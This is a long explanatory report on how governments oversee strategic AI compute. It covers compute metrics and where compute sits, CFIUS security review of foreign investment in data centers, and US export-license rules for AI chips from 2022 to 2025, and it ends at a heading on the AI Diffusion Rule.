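# Government oversight of strategic AI compute, and how states and firms plan for changing rules

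## What makes AI compute strategic, and who oversees it

AI compute is the processing capacity that companies and governments use to train and run artificial intelligence models. Most of it is in data centers full of specialized chips. Since about 2018, governments have come to treat those chips and data centers much as they treat ports or power plants. They review who may buy them, license hardware exports, subsidize construction and regulate the data inside. The United States has gone furthest, mainly through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls. The European Union, the United Kingdom, China and the Gulf states have their own rules and programs.

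### Inside a frontier data center

Such a site does its computing on accelerators, chips that carry out many simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia, the leading designer, sells its accelerators in servers of eight. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a study of AI as an instrument of national power, uses the server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips as its baseline, though the H100 is already near the end of its commercial life. The operator also installs storage, cooling, an electrical supply large enough for a small city, and network links fast enough for thousands of chips to work on one job.

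The leading AI supercomputer in March 2025 was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of 500 large clusters, Colossus had 200,000 AI chips, its hardware cost $7 billion, and it needed 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 households. SpaceX has since taken over xAI and now runs Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which *Geopolitics of AI*, a running data collection from the research institute Epoch AI, lists as the world's largest AI data center. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* also found that companies' share of the clusters' total performance grew fast between 2019 and 2025, while the share held by governments and universities shrank. States that want to oversee these systems therefore mostly have to regulate computers that companies own.

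*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for regulating compute, even though algorithms and data matter just as much to the result. Compute is detectable, because training a large model takes buildings that draw a lot of power. It is excludable, because a state can withhold chips from a buyer. It is also countable. Algorithms and trained models are files that anyone with a copy can duplicate, and training data are not much different.

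The industry's concentration also makes oversight easier. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*, five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) account for the large majority of the world's AI compute. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all the advanced chips. A license requirement that binds a handful of firms therefore reaches most of the supply.

Ansari lists several weak points in the argument. Regulators in the EU, the UK and the US have relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. Power meters cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and nobody has published a false-alarm rate for them. Software that classifies workloads has recognized AI training with 95% accuracy, but only in tests where the cloud customer was not trying to hide anything. Export controls depend on officials being able to find out where a chip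 went after its sale, but the controls do not provide a way to do so. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the same hardware, so chip counts become a less reliable measure of capability each year. These problems do not make data or algorithms easier to police, but they do mean that chips are easier to count when they leave the factory than after several resales.

### Operations, processing performance and megawatts

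An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. Lawmakers measure models by the total number of operations used to train them, and machines by the number they can perform per second. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers who use more than 10^25 operations to train a general-purpose model, including assessing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required US cloud providers to report clusters that could exceed 10^20 operations per second and had fast enough networking. An H100 chip performs at best about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At that rate, one chip would take about 320 years to perform 10^25 operations, and 10,000 chips would take about twelve days. In practice it would take longer, because no cluster runs at its peak throughout.

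A fixed threshold for total compute also becomes outdated. According to figures Ansari cites, the compute that goes into frontier models has doubled about every six months, so a threshold that once covered only a few exceptional models soon covers ordinary ones. Some researchers have already proposed raising the EU's threshold to 10^26.

Rates carry a further complication, the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each number that the chip handles. Shorter numbers make for faster, coarser arithmetic. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and half as many 16-bit ones, so two people could describe the same chip with figures a factor of two apart. BIS gets round this with total processing performance (TPP), its score for a single chip: the speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length. For the H100 the two routes agree:

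- at 8 bits, 1,979 × 8 = 15,832
- at 16 bits, 989.5 × 16 = 15,832

Most policy papers round the H100's TPP to about 16,000. Calculating it from Nvidia's data sheet requires halving the listed speeds, because Nvidia assumes a shortcut that skips zeros ("sparsity") and BIS does not. For a group of chips, BIS adds up their TPPs to get an aggregate TPP. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis of the November 2026 BIS rule on renting out chips abroad, puts the rule's threshold at roughly 760 H100s, which works out to an aggregate TPP of about 12 million.

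Analysts outside government usually prefer a nearly identical measure, the "H100-equivalent". In *AI Chip Owners*, Epoch AI calculates it by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100. Google's seventh-generation TPU scores about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Both measures use rated speed and leave out memory and software quality. Epoch warns that for Huawei's chips in particular, the rated figure may not match the performance users get.

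Megawatts measure how much electricity a site can draw, which matters to utilities and planning authorities. Epoch's rule of thumb is that a whole site needs roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networking and cooling also use electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. If all 200,000 chips in Colossus had drawn that much, they would have needed 140 megawatts and the site about 280, close to the 300 on record. Megawatts are a poor way to compare compute across hardware generations, though, because newer chips do more work per watt.

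### Where the compute is, and whose it is

In the most recent estimate by country, dated 27 October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records and data on domestic production to conclude that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The method works because Taiwan dominates chip packaging, so shipments leaving the island can be used to trace most of the world's supply, as 何 (2026) reported for a Taiwanese news service in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China's share by number of chips was 18%, so its chips are on average much weaker. The American share has risen from 60–63% in 2022–2024 to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a breakdown of Epoch's figures in Banyan Hill's investor newsletter, *Chart of the Week*.

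Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (April 2026) estimates that five American "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest fleets of data centers, owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The five are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, and Google alone owned about a quarter of the world total. Epoch calculated these figures by dividing chip vendors' sales among buyers, using company disclosures and analysts' estimates, so they don't depend on where the chips are located.

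On this count Chinese companies owned just over 5%, but the figure leaves out large amounts of smuggled chips and compute rented abroad. Epoch estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Vendors had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by then, so adding the median would raise the Chinese share to about 8%, close to the customs figure. ChinaTalk estimates that capacity rented abroad makes up about another fifth of China's supply as of November 2026.

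An older method is to add up the known clusters. In the 2025 study of 500 clusters, the United States had about 75% of the performance and China 15%. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using the same kind of data, treat the Chinese number as a lower bound because they could count only systems they had verified and China publishes little. Coverage is incomplete everywhere. Epoch AI's database of sites, *AI data centers*, covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute across 86 locations by September 2026. The American share looks firm, at 70% to 78% on every method, but the Chinese share, which matters to arguments about whether export controls work, ranges from 5% to 15% depending on what the analyst counts.

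The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they train on from cloud companies. One Epoch researcher's best guess is that those two and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of perhaps 16 million in operation. A regulator who looks only at who bought the chips will miss most of the companies that build frontier models.

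### Three kinds of oversight

Governments use industrial policy to decide what gets built, where and with whose money. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that by 2026 most G20 countries had budgeted for "sovereign AI", meaning national programs to secure a country's own AI capability, though a few very large national projects made up most of the disclosed investment. The policy tools are subsidies, land, power connections and, especially in the Gulf, state investment funds.

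In national-security review, officials decide who may own, buy or use the compute by examining foreign investments and licensing chip exports. The United States applied export licensing first to China and later far more widely. People often confuse national-security review with industrial policy. The CHIPS Act of 2022 funds chip factories, and the restrictions on exports of Nvidia's chips came from BIS rules of October 2022, but an S&P Global report on compute sovereignty attributes those restrictions to the act.

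Data governance concerns whose data a site holds and which state can demand it. S&P Global points out that a server in Germany can fall under American legal process if a company headquartered in the United States runs it, because jurisdiction depends on who owns and controls the server, not only on where it is. Under the CLOUD Act, US authorities can compel such a company to hand over data wherever it stores it. The company must also comply with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection.

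A single data center can come under three sets of regulators, none of which has to consult the others. Suppose a Singaporean company wants to open a data center in Malaysia with Nvidia chips, rent half of it to a Chinese firm and process European customers' records in the other half. Malaysian authorities decide on the land and the electricity. The U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides whether the chips may be shipped and whether the Chinese tenant may use them. European data regulators have jurisdiction over the records.

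| | Industrial policy | National-security review | Data governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Commerce Department (chip subsidies); Energy Department (federal sites, power) | Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), under the Treasury's chairmanship; BIS | Justice Department (transfers of sensitive data abroad); Federal Trade Commission |
| European Union | European Commission; EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (shared supercomputers) | Member states' investment screeners and export-licensing offices, with the Commission as coordinator | National data-protection authorities; European Data Protection Board |
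| United Kingdom | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Investment Security Unit (Cabinet Office); Export Control Joint Unit | Data-protection regulator (ICO) |
| China | National Development and Reform Commission; Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Ministry of Commerce; the Development and Reform Commission for inward investment | Cyberspace Administration of China |

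The US Commerce Department pays companies to make chips in the United States and, through BIS, stops them from selling some of those chips abroad. In the EU, member states make the security decisions, so an investor may get different decisions in two neighboring countries. On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), its members are to report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by early February 2027.

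### From "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence"

The name of that body reflects a change in official American vocabulary. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces in full. Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, though they need not alter earlier regulations, contracts or grants. The meaning is unchanged for now, because the order defines SI as federal law already defines "artificial intelligence", at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). "Superintelligence" ordinarily means a system far beyond human ability, but the legal term has no such requirement and can cover a simple image classifier.

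Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) argues that the order changes very little for companies right away. The order changes no statute and puts no duty on private parties. Its one consequential clause gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new statutory definition. Only Congress can adopt one, and doing so could bring products under, or remove them from, every law that uses the present term. For now, anyone looking for American rules on compute needs to search for both terms, because the older regulations use "AI" and the newer announcements use "SI".

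### Scenarios and forecasts

A data center takes years to plan and pay for, and some of these rules have not lasted that long. Trump revoked Biden's order on cluster reporting in January 2025, fifteen months after it appeared. Under the rule of November 2026, foreign data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have ninety days to obtain licenses. Planners often test their decisions against scenarios, which are internally consistent accounts of how the future could go. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, often with a probability attached, and events can prove it wrong. For example, ChinaTalk notes that the November rule does not yet cover data centers inside the United States, and its expectation that BIS will clarify the point is a forecast. A scenario would suppose that BIS has extended the rule to data centers in Virginia, and work out what an operator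 there with Chinese tenants stands to lose, which contracts it could end in time and who else might take the space. The operator can learn from the exercise even if it thinks the extension unlikely, provided the loss would be large enough.

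## From 2018: security review of foreign investment in data centers

President Ford created the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) by executive order in 1975. Congress put its reviews into law in 1988, when Japanese firms were buying American defense suppliers. The Treasury secretary chairs the committee, whose nine members include the secretaries of defense, commerce and energy. For most of its history, CFIUS could review a deal only if it might give a foreigner control of an American business. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 added minority investments in sensitive businesses and purchases of land near sensitive sites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. The new regulations took effect in February 2020.

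### Which deals the committee can review

CFIUS can still review any deal that gives a foreigner control of a US business, including the purchase of a whole data-center company. A minority investment qualifies for review only if the target is a "TID" business, meaning one that deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The investor must also get more than a financial return, such as a board seat, a say in decisions or access to non-public technical information. Buying or leasing land can qualify even if no business is involved, when the plot is near a listed military base or inside a port or airport.

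According to *From Server Farms to Security Concerns* (2026), a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, a data-center operator counts as a TID business if it shares a site with a submarine cable's landing station, makes or develops critical technology such as export-controlled computing hardware, or keeps sensitive personal data on US citizens. Owning a large number of AI chips is not one of the criteria, so an operator that buys Nvidia servers, rents them out for model training and stores no personal records may escape the rules on minority stakes, even though its chips make it strategic.

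New construction is another gap in CFIUS's authority. A foreign company that sets up an American subsidiary and builds a new data center (a "greenfield" investment) does not acquire an existing business, so CFIUS generally cannot review the project unless the land is near a sensitive site. Some members of Congress, concerned about Chinese companies, want to change this.

### Why a data center can be a security risk

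For each deal, CFIUS weighs the threat from the buyer, the weaknesses of the target and the damage that could follow. A data center's weaknesses depend mostly on what an owner can see and access.

BIS may refuse to license accelerators for a Chinese company, but a data center shareholder with access to the server halls could learn how the operator installs and networks them, or direct computing time to someone who could not have bought the chips. In its annual report for 2025, which the Treasury released in August 2026, CFIUS lists the transfer of technology to third parties among its concerns. It also treats firms that design or make chips as sensitive because many military systems depend on semiconductors.

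Customers' data can be useful to a foreign intelligence service. *Strengthening Transparency, Eligibility, and Jurisdictional Scope in Foreign Investment Reviews* (Swift and Soh, 2026), a submission from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, gives the example of the insurer Wright USA. When the Chinese group Fosun bought Wright USA in 2015, it gained access to the names, job titles and personal details of tens of thousands of US intelligence officials, some of them undercover. CFIUS looked into the purchase only afterwards. A data center that hosts an insurer's systems holds the same kind of files, though its operator can expose much less if customers encrypt everything and keep the keys.

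Data centers with government tenants raise a different concern, because the landlord knows where a federal agency's servers are and who services them, and could close the building. Some CFIUS agreements therefore require the company to keep supplying the government for a set period and to consult it before leaving a line of business.

A data center near a military base could easily hide surveillance equipment, because it is full of electronics, has its own power supply and is staffed at all hours. In 2024 President Biden ordered MineOne, a cryptocurrency miner with Chinese owners, to sell land within a mile of a nuclear-missile base in Wyoming. Of the presidential orders so far, this one comes closest to blocking a data center, because MineOne ran specialized computers on the site.

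### Filing, review and investigation

Parties to a deal must file in two situations. The first is when a foreign government obtains a "substantial interest" in a TID business, which the regulations define as the investor taking at least 25% of the votes in the business while a government holds at least 49% of the votes in the investor. The second is when the target makes critical technology that would need an export license to go to the buyer. Parties who fail to file risk a fine of $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is higher.

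For everyone else, filing is voluntary. Once CFIUS has cleared a deal, it has "safe harbor", meaning the government cannot reopen it unless the parties gave materially false information or broke their conditions. A deal without clearance stays open to review indefinitely. In 2025 CFIUS identified thousands of unreported deals that might have qualified, looked more closely at 90, opened inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine cases.

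The parties file together and choose between a short declaration and a full notice. CFIUS has 30 days to respond to a declaration. It can clear the deal, ask for a full notice, start its own review or tell the parties that it cannot decide from the information given, which lawyers call the "shrug". In 2025 it cleared 92 of 140 declarations (66%, down from 78% in 2024), asked for notices in 36 cases and could not decide on 11. The law firm HSF Kramer suggests that the committee may have become more selective, or that the government shutdown in autumn 2025 may have set it back. If a declaration fails, the parties have lost a month before the longer procedure starts.

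A full notice begins a review of up to 45 days. If CFIUS then sees an unresolved risk, it opens an investigation of up to 45 more days, or 60 in extraordinary circumstances. It also investigates deals that would give a foreign government control, unless it has already found that they do no harm. In 2025 it reviewed 207 notices and investigated 114. The median case that closed during investigation took 91 days.

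Reviews can last longer than these deadlines suggest. Parties who are still negotiating when time runs out often withdraw the notice and file it again, which restarts the review period. They withdrew 61 of the notices from 2025 and refiled 51. A deal that needs two full rounds can easily take half a year. Government shutdowns also pause the deadlines, and did so for more than 120 days in total between October 2025 and April 2026.

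### Conditions and presidential orders

If conditions could contain the risk, the parties can sign a mitigation agreement with the government. The 2025 agreements include bans on sharing technical information with the investor, separate computer networks, US-approved security officers or directors, and a government veto over moving stored data. One or more federal agencies then monitor the company through inspections and outside audits. At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions. Its agencies made 40 site visits that year, about half as many as in 2024.

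New agreements have become rarer. Based on figures in National Law Review's *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report*, CFIUS cleared 15 notices with an agreement in 2025, or about 7%, down from 23% in 2022, 21% in 2023 and 9.6% in 2024. Both that article and HSF Kramer link the decline to the investment policy that President Trump issued in February 2025. The timing only partly supports this, because the largest drop came in 2024, before the policy. The 2024 figure also counts each refiled deal only once. On the same basis, which leaves out the 37 notices that parties refiled within the year, the 2025 share is about 9%, only slightly below 2024.

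If no conditions would resolve its concerns, CFIUS can refer the deal to the president, though the parties often abandon it first. The president has 15 days to decide, and may block a deal only if there is credible evidence that the foreign buyer might threaten national security and no other law gives adequate protection. The Congressional Research Service counts 11 such orders since 1990, four of them in the semiconductor industry.

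Even a small deal can lead to an order. The latest, issued on 2 January 2026, concerned HieFo Corporation's $2.9 million purchase of Emcore's digital-chip business and its plant for making indium phosphide wafers. Data centers and AI clusters use chips of this kind to link servers by optical fiber. HieFo is registered in Delaware, but it counts as a foreign buyer under the law because a Chinese citizen controls it. It had closed the purchase in 2024, so the order required it to sell a business it had run for more than a year.

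Foreign investors cleared by CFIUS may still face state restrictions. ArentFox Schiff reports that at least 28 states have restricted foreign ownership of land or infrastructure in some form. Florida bars electric utilities from knowingly supplying large facilities controlled by "foreign entities of concern", and presumes that a 25% share of votes or profits gives control. Federal courts have so far let such state laws stand alongside CFIUS.

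### One deal, four versions

A hypothetical case shows how these rules combine. A sovereign wealth fund, wholly owned by a Gulf state, wants a minority stake in an American data-center operator. The operator rents space to a federal agency. It also stores patient records for a hospital chain, and those records make it a TID business.

In the mildest version, the fund puts in 10% as a passive partner, with no director, no veto and access only to the accounts. CFIUS would probably have no jurisdiction. Morgan Lewis' *Legal and National Security Hurdles Facing Sovereign Wealth Fund Investments* (2026), another law firm's guide, notes that some sovereign funds structure their stakes this way for that reason. If the fund stopped being passive, for example by sending its engineers to technical briefings, CFIUS could take an interest.

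If the fund instead takes 20% and one board seat, CFIUS has jurisdiction because a director can see customer contracts and security plans. Filing is still voluntary at 20%, but it would be wise given the federal tenant. The parties might well skip the declaration and file a notice. Between 2023 and 2025, investors from the United Arab Emirates filed 61 notices and only 15 declarations, while Japanese investors filed 62 notices and 45 declarations. CFIUS could plausibly clear the deal on condition that the director stays out of government business and nobody at the fund can access the patient records.

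The parties have to file because a fund wholly owned by a government would hold 30% of the votes. If the fund also gets vetoes over budgets or senior appointments, CFIUS may decide that it controls the operator, and control by a foreign government would normally lead to the investigation stage. The parties could avoid the argument about control by dropping the vetoes.

In the last version, the fund again takes a 20% stake and one board seat, but it also invests jointly with a Chinese state company and uses Chinese network equipment in its own offices. CFIUS has to ask who else might learn what the director learns. It could require the fund to keep its Chinese partners away from the investment, replace the equipment and accept outside audits. If it found no workable conditions, the parties would have to abandon the deal or leave the decision to the president. In 2025, parties abandoned seven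 notices, either because CFIUS found no workable conditions or because they refused the ones it proposed.

It is hard to say how closely real cases follow this pattern, because CFIUS must keep filings confidential and its published figures do not show the size of a stake or the reason for a condition. The figures suggest that data centers are still a small part of its work. Only eight of the 347 filings in 2025 concerned a business classed under computing infrastructure and hosting, though CFIUS may have counted some data-center companies as real estate.

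### The America First Investment Policy and known investors

Trump's America First Investment Policy of 21 February 2025 directs officials to use CFIUS to keep Chinese investors out of strategic sectors and to give investors from allied countries a "fast track". It criticizes "overly bureaucratic, complex, and open-ended" mitigation agreements (quoted by HSF Kramer) and calls for concrete measures with an end date. The administration also promises to ask Congress for authority over greenfield investment.

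The fast track has become the Known Investor Program. Frequent investors would answer a long questionnaire about their owners, managers, partners and suppliers before they have a deal to file, so that CFIUS already has this information when they do. According to CFIUS, a pilot has been running since May 2025 with a sample of repeat filers, and the program will not change the committee's jurisdiction or the statutory procedure. *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported in September that the Treasury planned to introduce the program in 2027.

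The Treasury Department's *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) proposed the entry requirements and invited comments until 18 March. An investor would need to have made at least three filings in the past three years and expect to make another within twelve months. Nobody from an "adversary country", such as China, could serve as a director or officer. Such a country's government could hold no more than 10% of the investor, and its companies and citizens no more than 25% each. The investor also could not use equipment from companies on certain US blacklists, one of which includes Huawei.

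The Gulf fund in the last version would fail that final test because of the Chinese equipment in its office network. It would probably pass if only a telephone company in its portfolio had the equipment, because the test covers the investor and whichever affiliates it chooses to enroll. CFIUS would still learn of the equipment because the questionnaire covers the portfolio, but the fund could stay in the program.

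The case for faster review is that CFIUS rarely objects to deals. The Treasury Department says CFIUS approved more than 90% of the deals it reviewed over the past five years, and about 70% in the first phase. If staff already know an investor's ownership and record, they can spend their time on riskier cases.

But the program may save little time. In 2025 the median declaration took 30 days and the median notice that closed in the review phase took 45, the full statutory period in each case. Knowing the investor in advance saves time only if the committee then finishes early, or if fewer cases go on to an investigation or a second filing. The Treasury has promised neither, and in February it was still asking the public what benefits the program should offer.

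Swift and Soh support the idea of the program in their submission but object that it would examine only those who volunteer. A hostile buyer will not fill in the questionnaire and can set up an American shell company in minutes. The Treasury has exempted over 99% of the companies that Congress wanted to disclose their owners. Swift and Soh propose full disclosure, and they would exclude investors from countries that US trade law classes as non-market economies or that help China and Iran evade sanctions. They also want CFIUS to review greenfield projects near sensitive sites or in sectors where filing is already compulsory.

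Their point about shell companies is strong, and HieFo's Delaware registration supports it, but it is an argument for better detection whether or not the known-investor program exists. The program does not exempt anyone from review, and giving a Japanese bank a quicker answer does not make a hidden buyer harder to find. The program could do harm if staff came to trust a known investor whose ownership or partners had since changed. Investors from allied countries can have ties that raise concern. CSIS's *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS* describes a German drug company's bid for another German firm with American operations, which CFIUS flagged because the bidder belonged to a Chinese investment company. The risk therefore depends largely on how often investors must update their answers, which the Treasury had left open.

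### The British and European regimes

Under the United Kingdom's National Security and Investment Act, a buyer must notify the government before acquiring more than 25% of a company in certain sensitive sectors, including data infrastructure. Ministers can also review smaller stakes that bring influence over a company, and they can impose conditions on a deal or block it. The Gulf fund would have to notify at 30%, as in America, and might face a review at 20%. Unlike the American rules, the British act also covers domestic buyers.

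In the European Union, the member states make the decisions, but a regulation lets governments and the European Commission exchange information and comment on one another's cases. Sectors, thresholds and deadlines vary widely by country, as Morgan Lewis points out, so the fund would have to go through two different procedures for data centers in France and Germany.

### American money in Chinese AI

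CFIUS reviews only foreign investment in the United States. Since 2 January 2025, Treasury rules have also restricted American investment in companies linked to China, Hong Kong or Macau that work on advanced chips, quantum technology or AI. The investor has to find out what the company does and then either notify the Treasury or stay out of the deal. The Treasury does not approve each investment.

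For AI, the rules depend largely on training compute. An American investor must notify the Treasury of a deal with a Chinese developer whose model took more than 10^23 operations to train. The investment is illegal above 10^25 operations, which is also the EU's threshold for extra duties on developers, or above 10^24 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Investing in developers of systems solely for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance is illegal regardless of compute. A hundred H100 chips at peak speed would reach 10^23 operations in about twelve days, so the duty to notify covers quite small developers.

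Congress wrote the program into law in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, which requires the Treasury to write broader rules. The Treasury published its draft, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), in October 2026, with comments due by 7 December. The draft keeps the division between deals investors must report and deals they may not make. Until the final version takes effect, the January 2025 rules still apply, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026).

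## 2022 to May 2025: export licenses for AI chips, first for China and then for the world

A foreign buyer that CFIUS keeps out of an American data center can still try to buy the same chips and install them at home. The United States controls those sales with export licenses. Most CFIUS filings are voluntary, but an exporter that needs a license must get it before shipping the chips. In October 2022 BIS began to require licenses for advanced AI chips going to China. In January 2025 it issued a rule that would have extended the requirement to the whole world, but it dropped the rule four months later.

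### How a license works

BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act, which Congress passed in August 2018 as part of that year's defense bill. The act lets BIS keep a list of controlled items and require licenses to export them. It covers shipments from the United States, sales from one foreign country to another ("reexports") and transfers within a country. Its aims partly conflict, because BIS must restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential while also protecting American technological leadership, which depends partly on sales abroad.

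The act also exempts BIS from the usual requirement that federal agencies publish a draft rule and invite comments on it. BIS issued its chip rules of 2022, 2023 and 2025 without a draft and asked for comments afterwards. The exemption lets BIS issue and withdraw rules quickly.

Entry 3A090 on the control list covers AI chips above certain limits, and entry 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain them. A single H100 therefore falls under 3A090, and a server with eight of them falls under 4A090.

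An exporter first finds the item's classification number and checks whether the destination requires a license for it. If so, a license exception may still allow the sale without one, provided the exporter meets its conditions. The exporter must also consider the buyer and the intended use, because some companies are on the Entity List, a blacklist, and some uses need a license whatever the destination. If the exporter sees a "red flag", or sign of something suspicious, it has to investigate. If doubts remain, it should ask BIS for advice or apply for a license.

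BIS reviews license applications with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. The regulations usually set a starting position for the review. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the license unless they find a problem. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the applicant has an unusually good case. Under case-by-case review, they start with neither presumption. Officials can also attach conditions to a license, such as security measures at the buyer's site.

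### Chips made outside the United States

Nvidia designs the H100 in California, but factories in Taiwan make it, so the chips can be shipped to Shenzhen without entering the United States. BIS regulates such shipments through its "foreign direct product" rules. *BIS Implements New Chinese Supercomputer and Semiconductor Manufacturing Export Controls* (2022), a guide by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes the rule that BIS wrote for AI chips in October 2022.

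American rules apply to a chip made abroad only under two conditions. First, the chip must be the direct product of certain American technology or software, or come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Second, the seller must know that the chip is going to a destination the rule covers. BIS says that making a chip that exceeds its limits is extremely difficult without American tools, so nearly all advanced AI chips meet the first condition. A reseller in Singapore may therefore need a license from Washington for a sale in which no American takes part.

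BIS can easily change the second test. In January 2025 it extended the rule to the whole world by replacing a list of countries with the word "worldwide".

### The October 2022 limits

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out the first controls on AI chips in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which also restricted the equipment China would need to make them itself. In a public briefing the same month, BIS (2022) said that the United States would now seek "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, rather than just staying a certain distance ahead.

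A chip fell under 3A090 if it exceeded limits on both its processing score, now called TPP, and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. The TPP limit was 4,800. The speed limit was 600 gigabytes per second, added up across all connections except those to volatile memory, according to *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022), a summary by another law firm, Covington. When thousands of chips train one model together, those with slow connections spend more of their time waiting.

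The license requirement took effect on 21 October 2022. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), it applied only to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would review applications with a presumption of denial. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the requirement to Macau in January 2023.

Because a chip needed a license only if it exceeded both limits, Nvidia could comply by reducing just one figure. It made versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links, called the A800 and H800, for Chinese customers. The H800 had the same TPP as the H100 but could exchange only 400 gigabytes per second with other Nvidia chips, compared with the H100's 900. Chinese companies could buy the A800 without a license for about a year, and the H800, which came out later, for only several months.

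### The October 2023 revision

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test because it had concluded that chips just outside the first rule were nearly as good for training AI models as the chips it covered. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself to require a license.

BIS added a second measure, "performance density", which is the chip's TPP divided by the area of its silicon in square millimeters. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 needs a license if its density is 5.92 or more. According to Export Compliance Daily, a trade news service, officials wanted to stop companies from buying larger numbers of small data-center chips that together would match the restricted ones. For example, a chip half the size of the H100, about 407 square millimeters, with a TPP of 4,700 would be under the 4,800 limit, but its density would be about 11.5, almost twice the threshold. Without the density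 test, a Chinese buyer could have replaced each H100 with three or four of these chips.

A lower band, 3A090.b, covers somewhat weaker chips:

- chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

Exporters can send these chips to China under a license exception if they notify BIS at least 25 days in advance, so that officials can object. The same procedure covers more powerful chips that the maker neither designed nor marketed for data centers, such as some gaming cards.

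After the revision, Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, whose published specifications were just below every limit. The table applies both rules to the H20 and the H800, with the H100 for comparison.

| | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,832 | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Link speed (gigabytes per second) | 900 | 400 | 900 |
| Performance density (814 mm² of silicon) | 19.4 | 19.4 | 2.9 |
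| October 2022 rule, sale to China | License | No license | No license |
| October 2023 rule, sale to China | License | License | No license |

The H20's TPP is 32 points below the lower band. In April 2025, BIS ended license-free sales of the chip without having to change the thresholds. It used an "is informed" letter, a notice that a named company needs a license for a stated item, user or use.

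The 2023 rule also expanded the license requirement to cover Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam as well as China. The requirement applied worldwide to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, so a Chinese group could not avoid it by taking delivery at a subsidiary in Malaysia.

These limits work only if someone knows how fast a chip is, and the factory that makes it may not. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes how designers could misstate a chip's performance, or have one company make the silicon and another package it into something more powerful. In 2023 BIS had told factories to be suspicious of designs with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory,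 but it later found that smaller designs could also exceed the limits. From January 2025 it therefore required a license for a broader class of advanced chips unless an approved designer or packaging company vouched for them, or the designer met other criteria. Factories can check the manufacturing process and the transistor count much more easily than a customer's claim about speed.

### Approved data centers abroad

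Since October 2023 a data-center company in the Gulf had needed a license for each order of advanced chips, though few people in Washington wanted to keep American chips out of the region. In September 2024 BIS offered an alternative by expanding its "validated end user" program, which already let approved recipients in China and India receive certain items without individual licenses. It opened the program to data centers in any country to which AI chip exports required a license, except those in Country Group D:5.

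The operator applied once, and BIS and its partner agencies examined its security, customers and ties to foreign militaries. If they approved the application, suppliers could ship to the sites named in the approval without applying for a license for each order. The operator had to report regularly and let officials inspect its records. BIS later specified that the company owning the chips should apply, because the building, the physical security and the computers often belong to different firms.

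### The AI Diffusion Rule: three groups of countries

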